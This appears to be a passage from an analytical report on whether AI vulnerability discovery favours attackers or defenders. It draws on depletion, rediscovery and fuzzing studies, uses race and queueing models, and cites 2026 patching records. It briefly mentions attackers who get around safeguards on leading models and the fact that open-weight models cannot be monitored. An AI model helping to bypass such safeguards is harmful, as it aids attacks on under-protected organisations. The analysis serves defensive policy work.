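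Organisations that hardly search for flaws may be the most exposed. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations": companies with old software, few security staff and slow updates. Most have escaped serious attack because skilled attackers are scarcer than vulnerable targets, and an attack makes sense only if its expected return exceeds its cost. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5 percent chance of bringing in $20,000. The expected return is $1,000, so an attack that takes $5,000 of skilled labour would lose money. If a model can do the work for $200, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though its security hasn't changed.

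Murphy and Stone expect this because AI systems can run much of an attack unattended, people with little training can use them, and investigators can no longer identify attackers by their personal habits. Large companies can be on the trailing edge too. In March 2017 the Apache project announced a flaw in Struts, a toolkit for web applications. The credit bureau Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had known from an audit years earlier that its patching was deficient.

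Some equipment will never get a fix. Schneier says much of the software in cars, cameras, refrigerators, pipelines and power grids has no security team to update it, and some can't be updated at all. Aas expects attacks on neglected software to become trivial. Flaws can disrupt services even before a break-in. From 21 October 2026, flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led some operators in Europe and elsewhere to take their sites offline, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026).

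The best reply, from Provos (2026) in *The day after the zero-days*, is that defenders can make each flaw matter less. In 1998 Provos wrote the OpenBSD code in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw. He has since found the flaw again with an open-source tool and weaker models, so he assumes that attackers and defenders are equally capable. He accepts that "there is no winning this race on patch cadence" and asks instead what an attacker can do after finding a flaw. An intruder who breaks into a server usually has to download more tools to it. Blocking the server's outgoing connections prevents this, even if the server is unpatched. Provos would also add hardware login keys and allow machines to run only approved programs. In his own analysis of public breach disclosures, three such controls would have hindered about 65 percent of the incidents.

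The formula for attack paths supports Provos. In the illustration, a control that cuts an attacker's chance of success at one step of every path from 20 percent to 2 percent lowers the chance of a breach from 55 percent to about 8 percent. He also thinks that one engineer with an AI system can now do most of the work of installing such controls, which used to take several senior specialists. But a company that can't keep up with patches seems unlikely to rebuild its network unprompted, and Murphy and Stone expect most trailing-edge organisations to invest only after substantial damage. They accept that well-equipped companies may benefit from AI. Mozilla could therefore be right about Firefox even if most companies whose staff use it fare as Murphy and Stone expect.

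### Flaws in code that models write

Even a well-equipped maker won't run out of flaws if new code brings in new ones fast enough. Suppose new code adds b flaws a month, and searching and fixing remove a share f of the existing stock each month. The stock settles at the level N where additions equal removals:

f × N = b, so N = b / f

The stock settles at the same level whatever its starting size. For example, if b is 100 new flaws a month and the removal rate is 20 percent, the stock settles at 500. If programmers use models to write three times as much code of the same quality, b rises to 300 and the stock to 1,500. If they also scan the new code and catch 80 percent of its flaws before release, b falls to 60 and the stock to 300, which is less than before the models arrived.

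Model-written code may push b up. Schneier wrote in April that the programs AI writes on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities. Models learned from a lot of insecure code, and many of the people who prompt them don't understand security. He names the AI agent OpenClaw as an example but gives no figures. He adds that models are improving and that their skill at finding flaws should help train them to write safer code. Murphy and Stone cite the analyst Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones.

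In a related concession, Mozilla says in a footnote that if AI systems write more of the code, programs may grow beyond human comprehension, and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. This would undercut Mozilla's main argument, which relies on people having designed Firefox so that they could understand it.

In an August 2026 report cited in the survey *SoK* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password concluded that model-written patches for complex, novel vulnerabilities often contain defects of their own. One of the patches that Anthropic's service proposed to curl was also defective. According to CSET, this commonly happens when a model tests its patch only against a known exploit. The patch may block that exploit but leave the root cause in place, so a small variation still works.

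Attackers could also add flaws on purpose. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses attackers who hide new vulnerabilities in patches they offer to overworked maintainers. It cites research estimating that such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and finding that automated defences catch only around 62 percent of attempts.

These findings make it likely that some fixes will themselves need correcting. They don't measure b, the number of flaws that new code adds after review and scanning, so they can't show that the stock of flaws will stay high. A maker that scans every change could end up with fewer flaws even if its model writes worse code than its programmers do. People who have a model write a small program for their own use are the least likely to scan it. Schneier thinks such programs are partly protected because outsiders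 rarely see the code unless somebody uploads it to a shared library.

### Attackers take the cheapest route

Most of the argument so far assumes that attackers' access depends on software flaws. Pesoli and colleagues object that attackers want access and will take the cheapest reliable way to get it. An attacker trying to tamper with a package registry, a site where programmers download shared code, might spend months looking for a usable flaw and still fail. Buying a stolen password, tricking a maintainer, recruiting an insider or setting up a fake company may be cheaper and more reliable.

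This limits how much attackers gain from cheaper exploits. Suppose access to a company costs $500 with a stolen password and $5,000 with a new exploit. If the exploit's price falls to $1,000, the attacker still buys the password and the company is no less safe. If the price falls to $300, the attacker switches to the exploit but saves only $200.

Headline counts of new vulnerabilities are a poor guide to the number of attacks, because attackers use very few of the vulnerabilities that become public. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, repeats an estimate from social media that 3 percent of all critical bugs in history had come to light within one month. But Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck data showing that only about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 had been confirmed as exploited by the end of that year.

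Records of real break-ins give the argument some support. Google's Mandiant found that 32 percent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with exploits, compared with 33 percent the year before. Over the same period, email phishing fell from 14 to 6 percent, while phishing by telephone rose to 11 percent, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). So attackers do switch routes, in this case partly from one kind of deception to another. Exploits were much less common in the cloud, where Mandiant traced 6 percent of compromises to them, 23 percent to telephone phishing and 16 percent to stolen credentials, SecurityWeek reports. In Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

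The telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report looks less favourable to this view. Security Point Break (2026) reports that attackers got in through exploits in 31 percent of cases in the 2026 edition, up from 20 percent a year earlier, while credential abuse fell to 13 percent. Part of that fall reflects a change in how Verizon classifies cases. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* adds that Verizon's researchers attribute the shift more to slow patching than to AI. Their data end in October 2025, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Neither Verizon's figures nor Mandiant's can show how the models of 2026 have affected attackers' choices. But exploits were already a common route in both datasets, so a fall in their price could matter more than the comparison with stolen passwords suggests.

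Attackers also face limits that have little to do with the price of tools. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives the example of attackers who hold back for fear of retaliation. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, studied Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, and found that the balance also depends on what an operation is worth to each side and how capable their organisations are. Provos partly shares this view. He argued in a Resilient Cyber interview, *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*, that cheap discovery changes far less than the headlines suggest, because companies already had more vulnerabilities than they could handle.

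Substitution protects some targets much better than others. Google introduced hardware login keys around 2010 and, according to Provos, has since reported no case of an attacker phishing an employee's credentials. Where the cheaper routes are closed, an attacker may have to use an exploit, so its price matters a great deal. Pesoli and colleagues also warn that the public record undercounts expensive zero-days, because attackers use them quietly against targets that seldom show up in breach statistics. By contrast, the danger to small firms in Murphy and Stone's argument comes from a larger number of attacks. Cheaper AI labour increases that number whether the attacker uses a new flaw, an old one or a stolen password.

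### More searching on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, showed that the same improvement in tools can help attackers at first and defenders later. Their model has a system with N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, where one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a vulnerability that the defender has missed:

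expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker's average number of zero-days is the number of vulnerabilities it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If there are ten vulnerabilities and equal effort lets each side find one, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average. That rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching mostly produces flaws that only the attacker knows about. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days.

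In the model, the attacker must put in N / (N − D) units of effort to expect one zero-day, where D is the defender's effort. If N is 10, the attacker needs two units when the defender has put in five, and ten when the defender has put in nine. If the defender has put in more than nine, no amount of effort is enough for the attacker to expect one.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new vulnerabilities appear, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no vulnerabilities are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds under reasonable changes, such as diminishing returns to effort. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better, because a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero-day. New flaws are a bigger problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage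 only if defenders can find a large majority of their vulnerabilities and do so faster than new ones appear.

The model helps explain why informed people disagree. Anderson's product with a million bugs is far short of the halfway point, so more searching helps attackers. Mozilla believes that Firefox is past it or soon will be. A trailing-edge organisation that never searches the custom software it runs has D = 0. The formula then reduces to the attacker's own effort, up to N, so better tools help only the attacker. Murphy and Stone criticise work in this tradition for assuming that defenders will invest. The model also counts only zero-days, so it leaves out stolen passwords and old flaws that users haven't patched.

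It also treats a vulnerability as harmless once the defender finds it, but by November Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the number of findable flaws shrinks and whether repair keeps pace with discovery. If the number shrinks and fixes reach users in time, Mozilla's optimism is justified, at least for maintained software. If new code replaces the flaws that are fixed, or fixes arrive after the exploits, attackers could keep their advantage for years. Pesoli and colleagues' argument depends less on either condition, but it would also weaken if flaws stayed plentiful and unrepaired for long enough to make exploits the cheapest way to break in.

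## Whether flaws run out, and whether both sides find the same ones

Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws that would each let an intruder in, and its maker fixes 100 of them. An attacker needs to find only one of the remaining 9,900, so the search is hardly any harder. If the program had only 120 such flaws, the same 100 fixes would make the search take about six times as long. Fixing a flaw also prevents no attacks if no attacker would ever have found it. Security researchers have argued about whether flaws run out, and whether attackers and defenders find the same ones, since the early 2000s, when people still did most of the searching by hand.

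### When announcing a flaw does more good than harm

Rescorla raised the sharpest doubts in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper for a 2004 workshop on the economics of security. It compares two histories of the same flaw. In one, a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw and the maker announces it with a fix. Attackers learn of it from the announcement and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix, which costs society C_pub. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly, which costs C_priv. Eventually somebody notices, the maker announces a fix, and attackers break into unfixed machines as before, which adds C_pub.

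A researcher who finds a flaw and stays silent risks the second history with probability p, the chance that an attacker rediscovers it. Telling the maker therefore lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if secret use does a quarter as much damage as the attacks after an announcement, p must exceed 1 / 1.25, or 80 percent.

Rescorla estimated p from how quickly people were using up the stock of flaws. If a program release has a limited number of flaws and people find them in random order, discoveries should tail off as the stock shrinks. If discoveries continue at a constant rate, the stock must be so large that the chance of anyone finding a particular flaw again is close to zero. Rescorla looked for a decline in 1,678 vulnerabilities from a US government index. Four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed no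 clear decline. When flaws were grouped by the year they entered the code, only the 1999 group showed one. Even a calculation that Rescorla deliberately biased towards finding depletion gave the flaws a half-life of about two and a half years.

With a half-life that long, keeping a flaw secret has some value even if attackers eventually find everything, because it postpones the damage, and economists give later harm less weight than the same harm today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, announcing a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker costs at least 12 percent more than discovery by a researcher. At 12 percent a year, it must cost at least 52 percent more. Rescorla doubted that the difference was so large and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from them.

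The main weakness is that Rescorla could not measure how hard people were searching. The rate of discovery would also stay constant if the stock of flaws were shrinking while the number of searchers grew enough to compensate. Rescorla also limited the conclusion to routine publication of familiar kinds of flaws, allowed that automatic discovery might be worthwhile, and noted that faster patching would lower C_pub. The argument hardly applies to a maker who scans new code before release, since no user is running that code yet and C_pub is zero. It applies much better to a large number of announcements about old software that users are slow to update.

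### Signs of depletion

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), objected that Rescorla's index did not reliably record when a flaw entered the code. They worked through OpenBSD's version history by hand to date 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the release at the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would explain.

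They then tried seven statistical models of how discoveries slow down. The only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found 67.6 percent of the old flaws, or about 87 of 129, leaving 42 to find. A cruder method, which ecologists use to estimate fish stocks from two successive catches, gives a similar total. It assumes that each half of the study removed the same share of the flaws then present. Since the first half found 58 flaws and the second found 28, that share was 1 − 28/58, or 52 percent, and the total was 58 / 0.52, or about 112.

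Both estimates assume that people searched equally hard throughout, but Ozment and Schechter say they had no measure of effort or skill. They also sometimes had to count a bundle of fixes as a single flaw, which may make depletion look faster than it was. Even so, the decline was slow. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found, in a project that had prioritized security from early on.

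The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 dates from 1998, so it went unreported through most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Their figure of 42 is at best an estimate of how many flaws people with the tools of that time would have gone on to find. A new tool can suddenly increase the number of findable flaws even if no one adds any to the code.

Later work supports the view that flaws run out slowly. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although developers did not necessarily write more secure code than before. A program can also have few known vulnerabilities because few people are looking for them. OpenSSL drew intense attention in 2014 after Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read parts of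 a server's memory. By the end of 2016 the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). The paper therefore rejects the number of known vulnerabilities as a measure of security.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

When Rescorla's paper appeared, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in Simon's experience, other people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that nobody had studied enough. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) made the largest public count, *Taking Stock*, by searching the records of four projects for flaws that at least two separate parties had reported.

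| Software | Period | Flaws examined | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The flaws are all of high or critical severity, except in the OpenSSL figures, which also include medium ones. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues also cite an earlier figure of just under 8 percent from Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, which counted how often Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one finder.

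These rates are probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the records include only rediscoveries made between the first report and the fix. That period can be as short as a week for an open-source project. Projects also lose track of duplicates. Two teams independently found Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for about three years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one team.

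Herr and colleagues count it as a rediscovery when Google's own fuzzer and an outsider find the same bug, even if the outsider used a similar fuzzer. This makes sense, because attackers can use widely available tools too. It also means the rediscovery rate depends on which tools people have in common.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines the question from the attackers' side. It covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a private group, which RAND calls BUSBY and treats as a stand-in for a government's hackers. Other people typically found and made public 0.87 percent of the group's secret flaws over 90 days and 5.7 percent over a year. Over all 14 years, the figure was 40 percent. Flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter stayed secret for less than about a year and a half, and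 another quarter for more than nine and a half years.

The two studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. Herr and colleagues counted bug hunters searching the same product in the same months, while RAND followed flaws that skilled specialists had thought worth turning into exploits. Neither could measure the overlap that matters most here, between the flaws that makers find and those that attackers hold. Ablon says the ideal would be to compare several private collections. Herr and colleagues give one example of such an overlap, from a leak of US National Security Agency tools. Other people had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak in use, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on such a small sample.

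All of these figures also come from a time when searching was expensive. If two parties search independently, an attacker's chance of having found a particular flaw equals the share of all the program's flaws that the attacker finds, so finding 40 percent of them gives a 40 percent chance. Cheap models raise that share for anyone who uses them, so Rescorla's p should be higher now than in 2004, and secret flaws should stay secret for less time than RAND found.

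### The cost of the next flaw

Fuzzing provides good measurements of how a search slows down. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the number of machines added at most about the same number of new vulnerabilities. In symbols, with M machines and constants a and b,

vulnerabilities found ≈ a + b × log₂ M

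If each doubling adds one flaw, for example, then ten more flaws take 2^10, or 1,024, times as many machines.

Finding known flaws again is much cheaper, because doubling the number of machines halves the time. Böhme and Falk calculate that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine finds in 5 hours and 40 minutes. They rescaled the timings of ordinary runs instead of running all 512 machines, and assumed that the machines would lose no time coordinating, so real costs would be higher.

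Their explanation uses a simple model in which the fuzzer draws inputs at random. If p_i is the chance that one input triggers flaw i, then after n inputs

expected number of flaws found = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Flaws that many inputs trigger turn up first, and far fewer inputs trigger the ones that remain. If one flaw takes a thousand inputs to find on average, the next might take ten thousand and the one after that a hundred thousand. Doubling the number of machines halves the wait for each flaw, but the wait still grows with each new flaw.

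Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs. Google then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 5 million machines would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another critical bug in a month. Even with 250 million machines, the attacker would find no more than five. A defender who searches first with the same tool and fixes the bugs it finds is therefore very hard to overtake. If the defender leaves the five bugs unfixed, the attacker can find them again cheaply.

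This result may well carry over to repeated runs of one language model, since each run also finds some flaws and misses others partly by chance. In the Windows kernel test, Grok found 18 bugs, then six, then one. A logarithmic curve through the first two figures would predict three or four for the third, so the search slowed at least as sharply as fuzzing does, although these numbers are too small to prove much.

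Böhme and Falk's curves describe more work by the same fuzzer, so they do not carry over to a change of model. A random input may have almost no chance of triggering a flaw that a good reader of the code would notice at once, so a model that reads code better starts on a new curve. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that the number of flaws is finite but that searchers are "nowhere near the saturation point", because each more capable model exposes flaws that earlier tools could not reach. It notes that ten years of continuous automated analysis did not exhaust the flaws in OpenSSL. AISLE has a commercial interest in there being more to find, but the OpenSSL example is fair.

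### Estimating the stock from two scans

A maker can estimate what is left by scanning the same code twice and comparing the results. Biologists call the method capture–recapture, because they use it to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. As an illustration, suppose one scan finds 200 flaws and another finds 150, with 60 in common. The second scan found 60 of the first scan's 200 flaws, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws in the program, the total is

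N = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the scans found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different flaws, so about 210 remain.

The estimate works only if a flaw found by the first scan is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two runs of the same model break this condition, as do two models trained on similar code, because both find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose the program has 500 flaws and the scans find 200 and 150, with 140 in common. The formula then gives 200 × 150 / 140, or about 214. The two scans have found 210 different flaws, so the maker would think about four were left when 290 remain.

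Using tools with opposite strengths makes the estimate of how many flaws exist too high. For example, a fuzzer finds crashes and a careful reader finds faulty login checks, so their findings overlap little. The estimate also comes out too high if nobody notices that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

The large overlap that ruins the estimate helps a defender who scans first. Suppose the maker finds and fixes 200 flaws, and an attacker's scan of the original program finds 150. If the overlap is 60, the fixes leave the attacker with 90 flaws. If it is 140, the attacker has only 10, although the program contains 300 unfixed flaws in both cases. Users are protected only once they install the fixes, and until then the attacker can exploit all 150. The protection also depends on the attacker using a similar tool, and is strongest when both sides use the same model.

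### Repeated scans in 2026

Different people now find the same flaws using AI models. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) attributes the duplicate reports that curl receives to more than one person running the same tools. Provos used weaker models to find the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but only after Anthropic had announced it. Neither example gives a rate. A count of duplicates at a project like curl, with the tools each reporter used, would be better evidence than any of the older studies of how often attackers and defenders now find the same flaws.

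The evidence on whether curl is running out of flaws is mixed. Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious, perhaps because searchers have already found many of the worst flaws or because more people now report trivial ones. He thinks the wave "probably slows down" eventually, but expects the number of reports to rise further first as the tools improve. Anthropic's scan in November still found five vulnerabilities in curl, a small program that people had searched with AI tools all year.

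Firefox provides the best series of data, because Mozilla received the findings from both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and rated their severity. Ben Asher and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in a two-week campaign. Fourteen were high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Mozilla fixed most of the 22 in Firefox 148, and two versions later it fixed the 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview.

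The fish-stock method doesn't work on these figures. The second search was far more thorough than the first and found twelve times as many flaws, which makes the formula's result negative. Mozilla's own testing system and larger effort account for part of the difference, and new code may have introduced some of the flaws. But the first search clearly missed most of the findable flaws. A maker who had scanned once with Opus 4.6 and fixed the results would have been badly wrong to conclude that the code was nearly clean.

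It is less clear that Opus 4.6 could not have found those flaws. Nobody has published what it would have found in Mozilla's system with the same budget, or what Mythos Preview finds on a second pass over the repaired code. If the second pass finds little, Mythos Preview has already found most of what it can. If a stronger model then finds hundreds more, many flaws remain and each new model will start the search again. Mozilla could still be right that the defects are finite, but finding them all would take years.

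Elsewhere, the public figures come mostly from first scans. Anthropic reported in May that, after a month with Mythos Preview, most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. These figures show that there were many flaws to find at the start, but not how fast the number is falling.

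### Who can run which models

A defender can scan first only by starting earlier or using a better model. Anthropic tried to give defenders both advantages when it introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It limited the model to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It charged five times as much per token as it did for Opus 4.6, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

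In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. It planned a general release once it had developed better safeguards. Its publicly available models already had safeguards against misuse for hacking, and a verification programme let security professionals work without some of these restrictions. Companies outside the Mythos programme could still scan their own code. Defenders used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product for business customers.

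These restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without a company being able to turn them away or monitor their requests. In the Windows kernel test, DeepSeek found about a sixth as many bugs as the best model, but at the lowest cost per bug, so an attacker could afford to run it far longer. But if model searches find new bugs more and more slowly, as fuzzing does, the extra runs would close little of the gap.

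Nobody has measured how long open-weight models take to find the flaws that a restricted model could already find. Open-weight models generally trail the best ones by some months, and Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. A fair estimate of defenders' head start is therefore several months, and probably less than a year. It would be shorter against attackers who get around the safeguards on a leading model or a government with a strong model of its own.

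Those months are worth much more to some organisations than to others. Mozilla had early access and engineers ready to act on the results, so it could use the time well. By 22 May, maintainers of other open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. An organisation with no early access, whose custom software no partner scans, gets no head start.

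## Whether repair can keep pace with discovery and attack

When defenders find a flaw first, users are protected only once they have installed the fix, and attackers can find the same flaw in the meantime. Whether defenders stay ahead depends on how fast each side searches and how fast repairs reach users.

### A race between two searches and a repair

Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at rate a and the defender finds it at rate d. Once the defender finds it, a fix reaches users at rate r. The average wait for each step is one divided by its rate, so attackers with a rate of 0.1 per year would take ten years on average to find the flaw.

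The defender finds the flaw before the attackers with probability d / (a + d), which is the defender's share of the combined rate. Attackers keep searching during the repair, and the repair finishes before they succeed with probability r / (a + r). Both things have to happen, so

chance that the fix comes first = d / (a + d) × r / (a + r)

The table gives an illustration with invented yearly rates.

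| Situation | a | d | r | Flaws that reach an attacker first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 24% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 2 | 47% |
| Both searches and repair are ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 20 | 24% |
| Only the defender searches ten times faster | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 7% |

When both sides search ten times faster, the defender still finds the flaw first 80 percent of the time. But attackers now need one year on average instead of ten, so they are more likely to find the flaw during a six-month repair. A defender who finds it first completes the repair before attackers find it in only 67 percent of cases, down from 95. If repair also becomes ten times faster, everything happens sooner and the odds return to their original values. The last row is the situation Anthropic tried to create by giving Mythos Preview to defenders first.

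The formula assumes that the rates stay constant, that neither side learns from the other and that repairs never wait in a queue. It also treats all flaws alike. In practice, a and d are both high for flaws that models find easily, so slow repair is most harmful for those flaws.

Attackers learn from released fixes. If a user takes 30 days on average to install a fix, and attackers take seven days on average to build an exploit from it, the chance that the user installs the fix before attackers have an exploit is 7 / (7 + 30), or 19 percent.

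Reports also wait longer for repair as their number approaches what a team can handle. If a team can handle c reports a month and m arrive, the simplest queueing model gives an average time of 1 / (c − m) months from arrival to completion. A team that can handle 20 reports a month would complete each one an average of about three days after it arrives if ten arrive a month, and a month after it arrives if 19 do. If more than 20 arrive each month, the backlog grows without limit. Real increases have been much larger than from ten to 19. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, according to a comment republished by Willison (2026). About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

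### What happened to the flaws Anthropic reported

The best public record of repairs is Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which covers open-source software. These are its totals for 2 November 2026, at all severity levels.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
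| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and these may include false alarms. Many other flaws had been confirmed but not reported to a maintainer, because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

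Known patches cover 12 percent of the reports. In May the share was 14 percent, or 75 of 530, but that count included only flaws of high or critical severity, so the two figures don't show a trend. Anthropic said the May figure was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and the people who do the repairs were already overloaded.

The first reason refers to the software industry's convention that a finder normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. Many reports were well inside that period in May, but that explains much less by November. Anthropic had sent maintainers at least 1,484 reports by 22 May, made up of 1,129 unchecked reports and at least 355 checked ones. Even if all 629 known patches belonged to that group, fewer than half of its flaws had a known patch more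 than five months later.

The true share of repaired vulnerabilities is probably higher than 12 percent, though no one can say by how much. Anthropic later found that many of its reports duplicated one another and stopped counting the duplicates, which is why some of November's totals are lower than October's. It also has to search for unannounced patches itself, using Claude, and probably misses some. Some real bugs may also remain unpatched because a maintainer reasonably decided they didn't need a fix.

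In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This average can include only flaws that already have a patch, so it may understate how long repairs take. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down so that they could design fixes.

A second public record looks only a little better. Trail of Bits is a security company that runs its own AI search of open-source code, and its *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them (23 percent), and another 213 had proposed fixes that were not yet merged. The remaining 1,357 had neither, although the total includes reports closed during triage.

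### Where maintainers' time goes

Assessing a bug report often takes longer than writing the fix. In the slides for his October talk, Stenberg says that assessing a report to curl takes hours to days, that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Reports rarely include a fix. He also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which a model scanned a 1.8-million-line business application for $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, triage would take 1,780 hours, or most of a working year for one person.

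GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried to do that work for maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot called Codename MDASH that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the flaws by hand and worked out how to fix them, spending about two days on each project, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). A maintainer of the image-processing tool ImageMagick said that just reading and understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

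By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, a far higher share than on Anthropic's dashboard. The reports had been checked and came with a proposed fix, which probably explains much of the difference. But the comparison isn't a fair test, because all six projects already received money from a GitHub security fund and got an average of only 16 or 17 reports each.

Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release. The delay matters because most users install releases, while attackers can read an open-source project's latest code. Sometimes a fix never reaches a release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, described cases where maintainers had repaired a vulnerability in the main branch, where development happens, but had not copied the repair to the latest release, a step called backporting.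 The public note attached to the change often named the security advisory, so an attacker could find the change with a search.

By Nisimi's own count, there are thousands of these gaps. He blames a process that still depends on people. Only the maintainers know which old versions they support, and small teams tend to work on features before automating their releases. Other parts of the system have delays too. Craig-Wood says that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so rclone's security releases go out without one.

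Some money has started to arrive. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team for the wider PHP ecosystem, paid for by a grant from the open-source security programme Alpha-Omega. Anthropic works with the same programme to help maintainers triage reports. *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announces that GitHub is adding $5.5 million to its Secure Open Source Fund, part of it as credits for Microsoft's cloud computing service. Most of these projects already have enough computing power, and a maintainer who spends the credits on more scanning could end up with a longer queue of reports.

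### Companies that repair their own code

A company that scans its own product can skip much of this process. It doesn't have to persuade a volunteer that a flaw is real or negotiate a publication date, and it can assign paid staff to the repairs. Anthropic says this is a large part of why its business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in the whole year the dashboard covers. The customers' total comes without severity ratings, so it may include many minor flaws.

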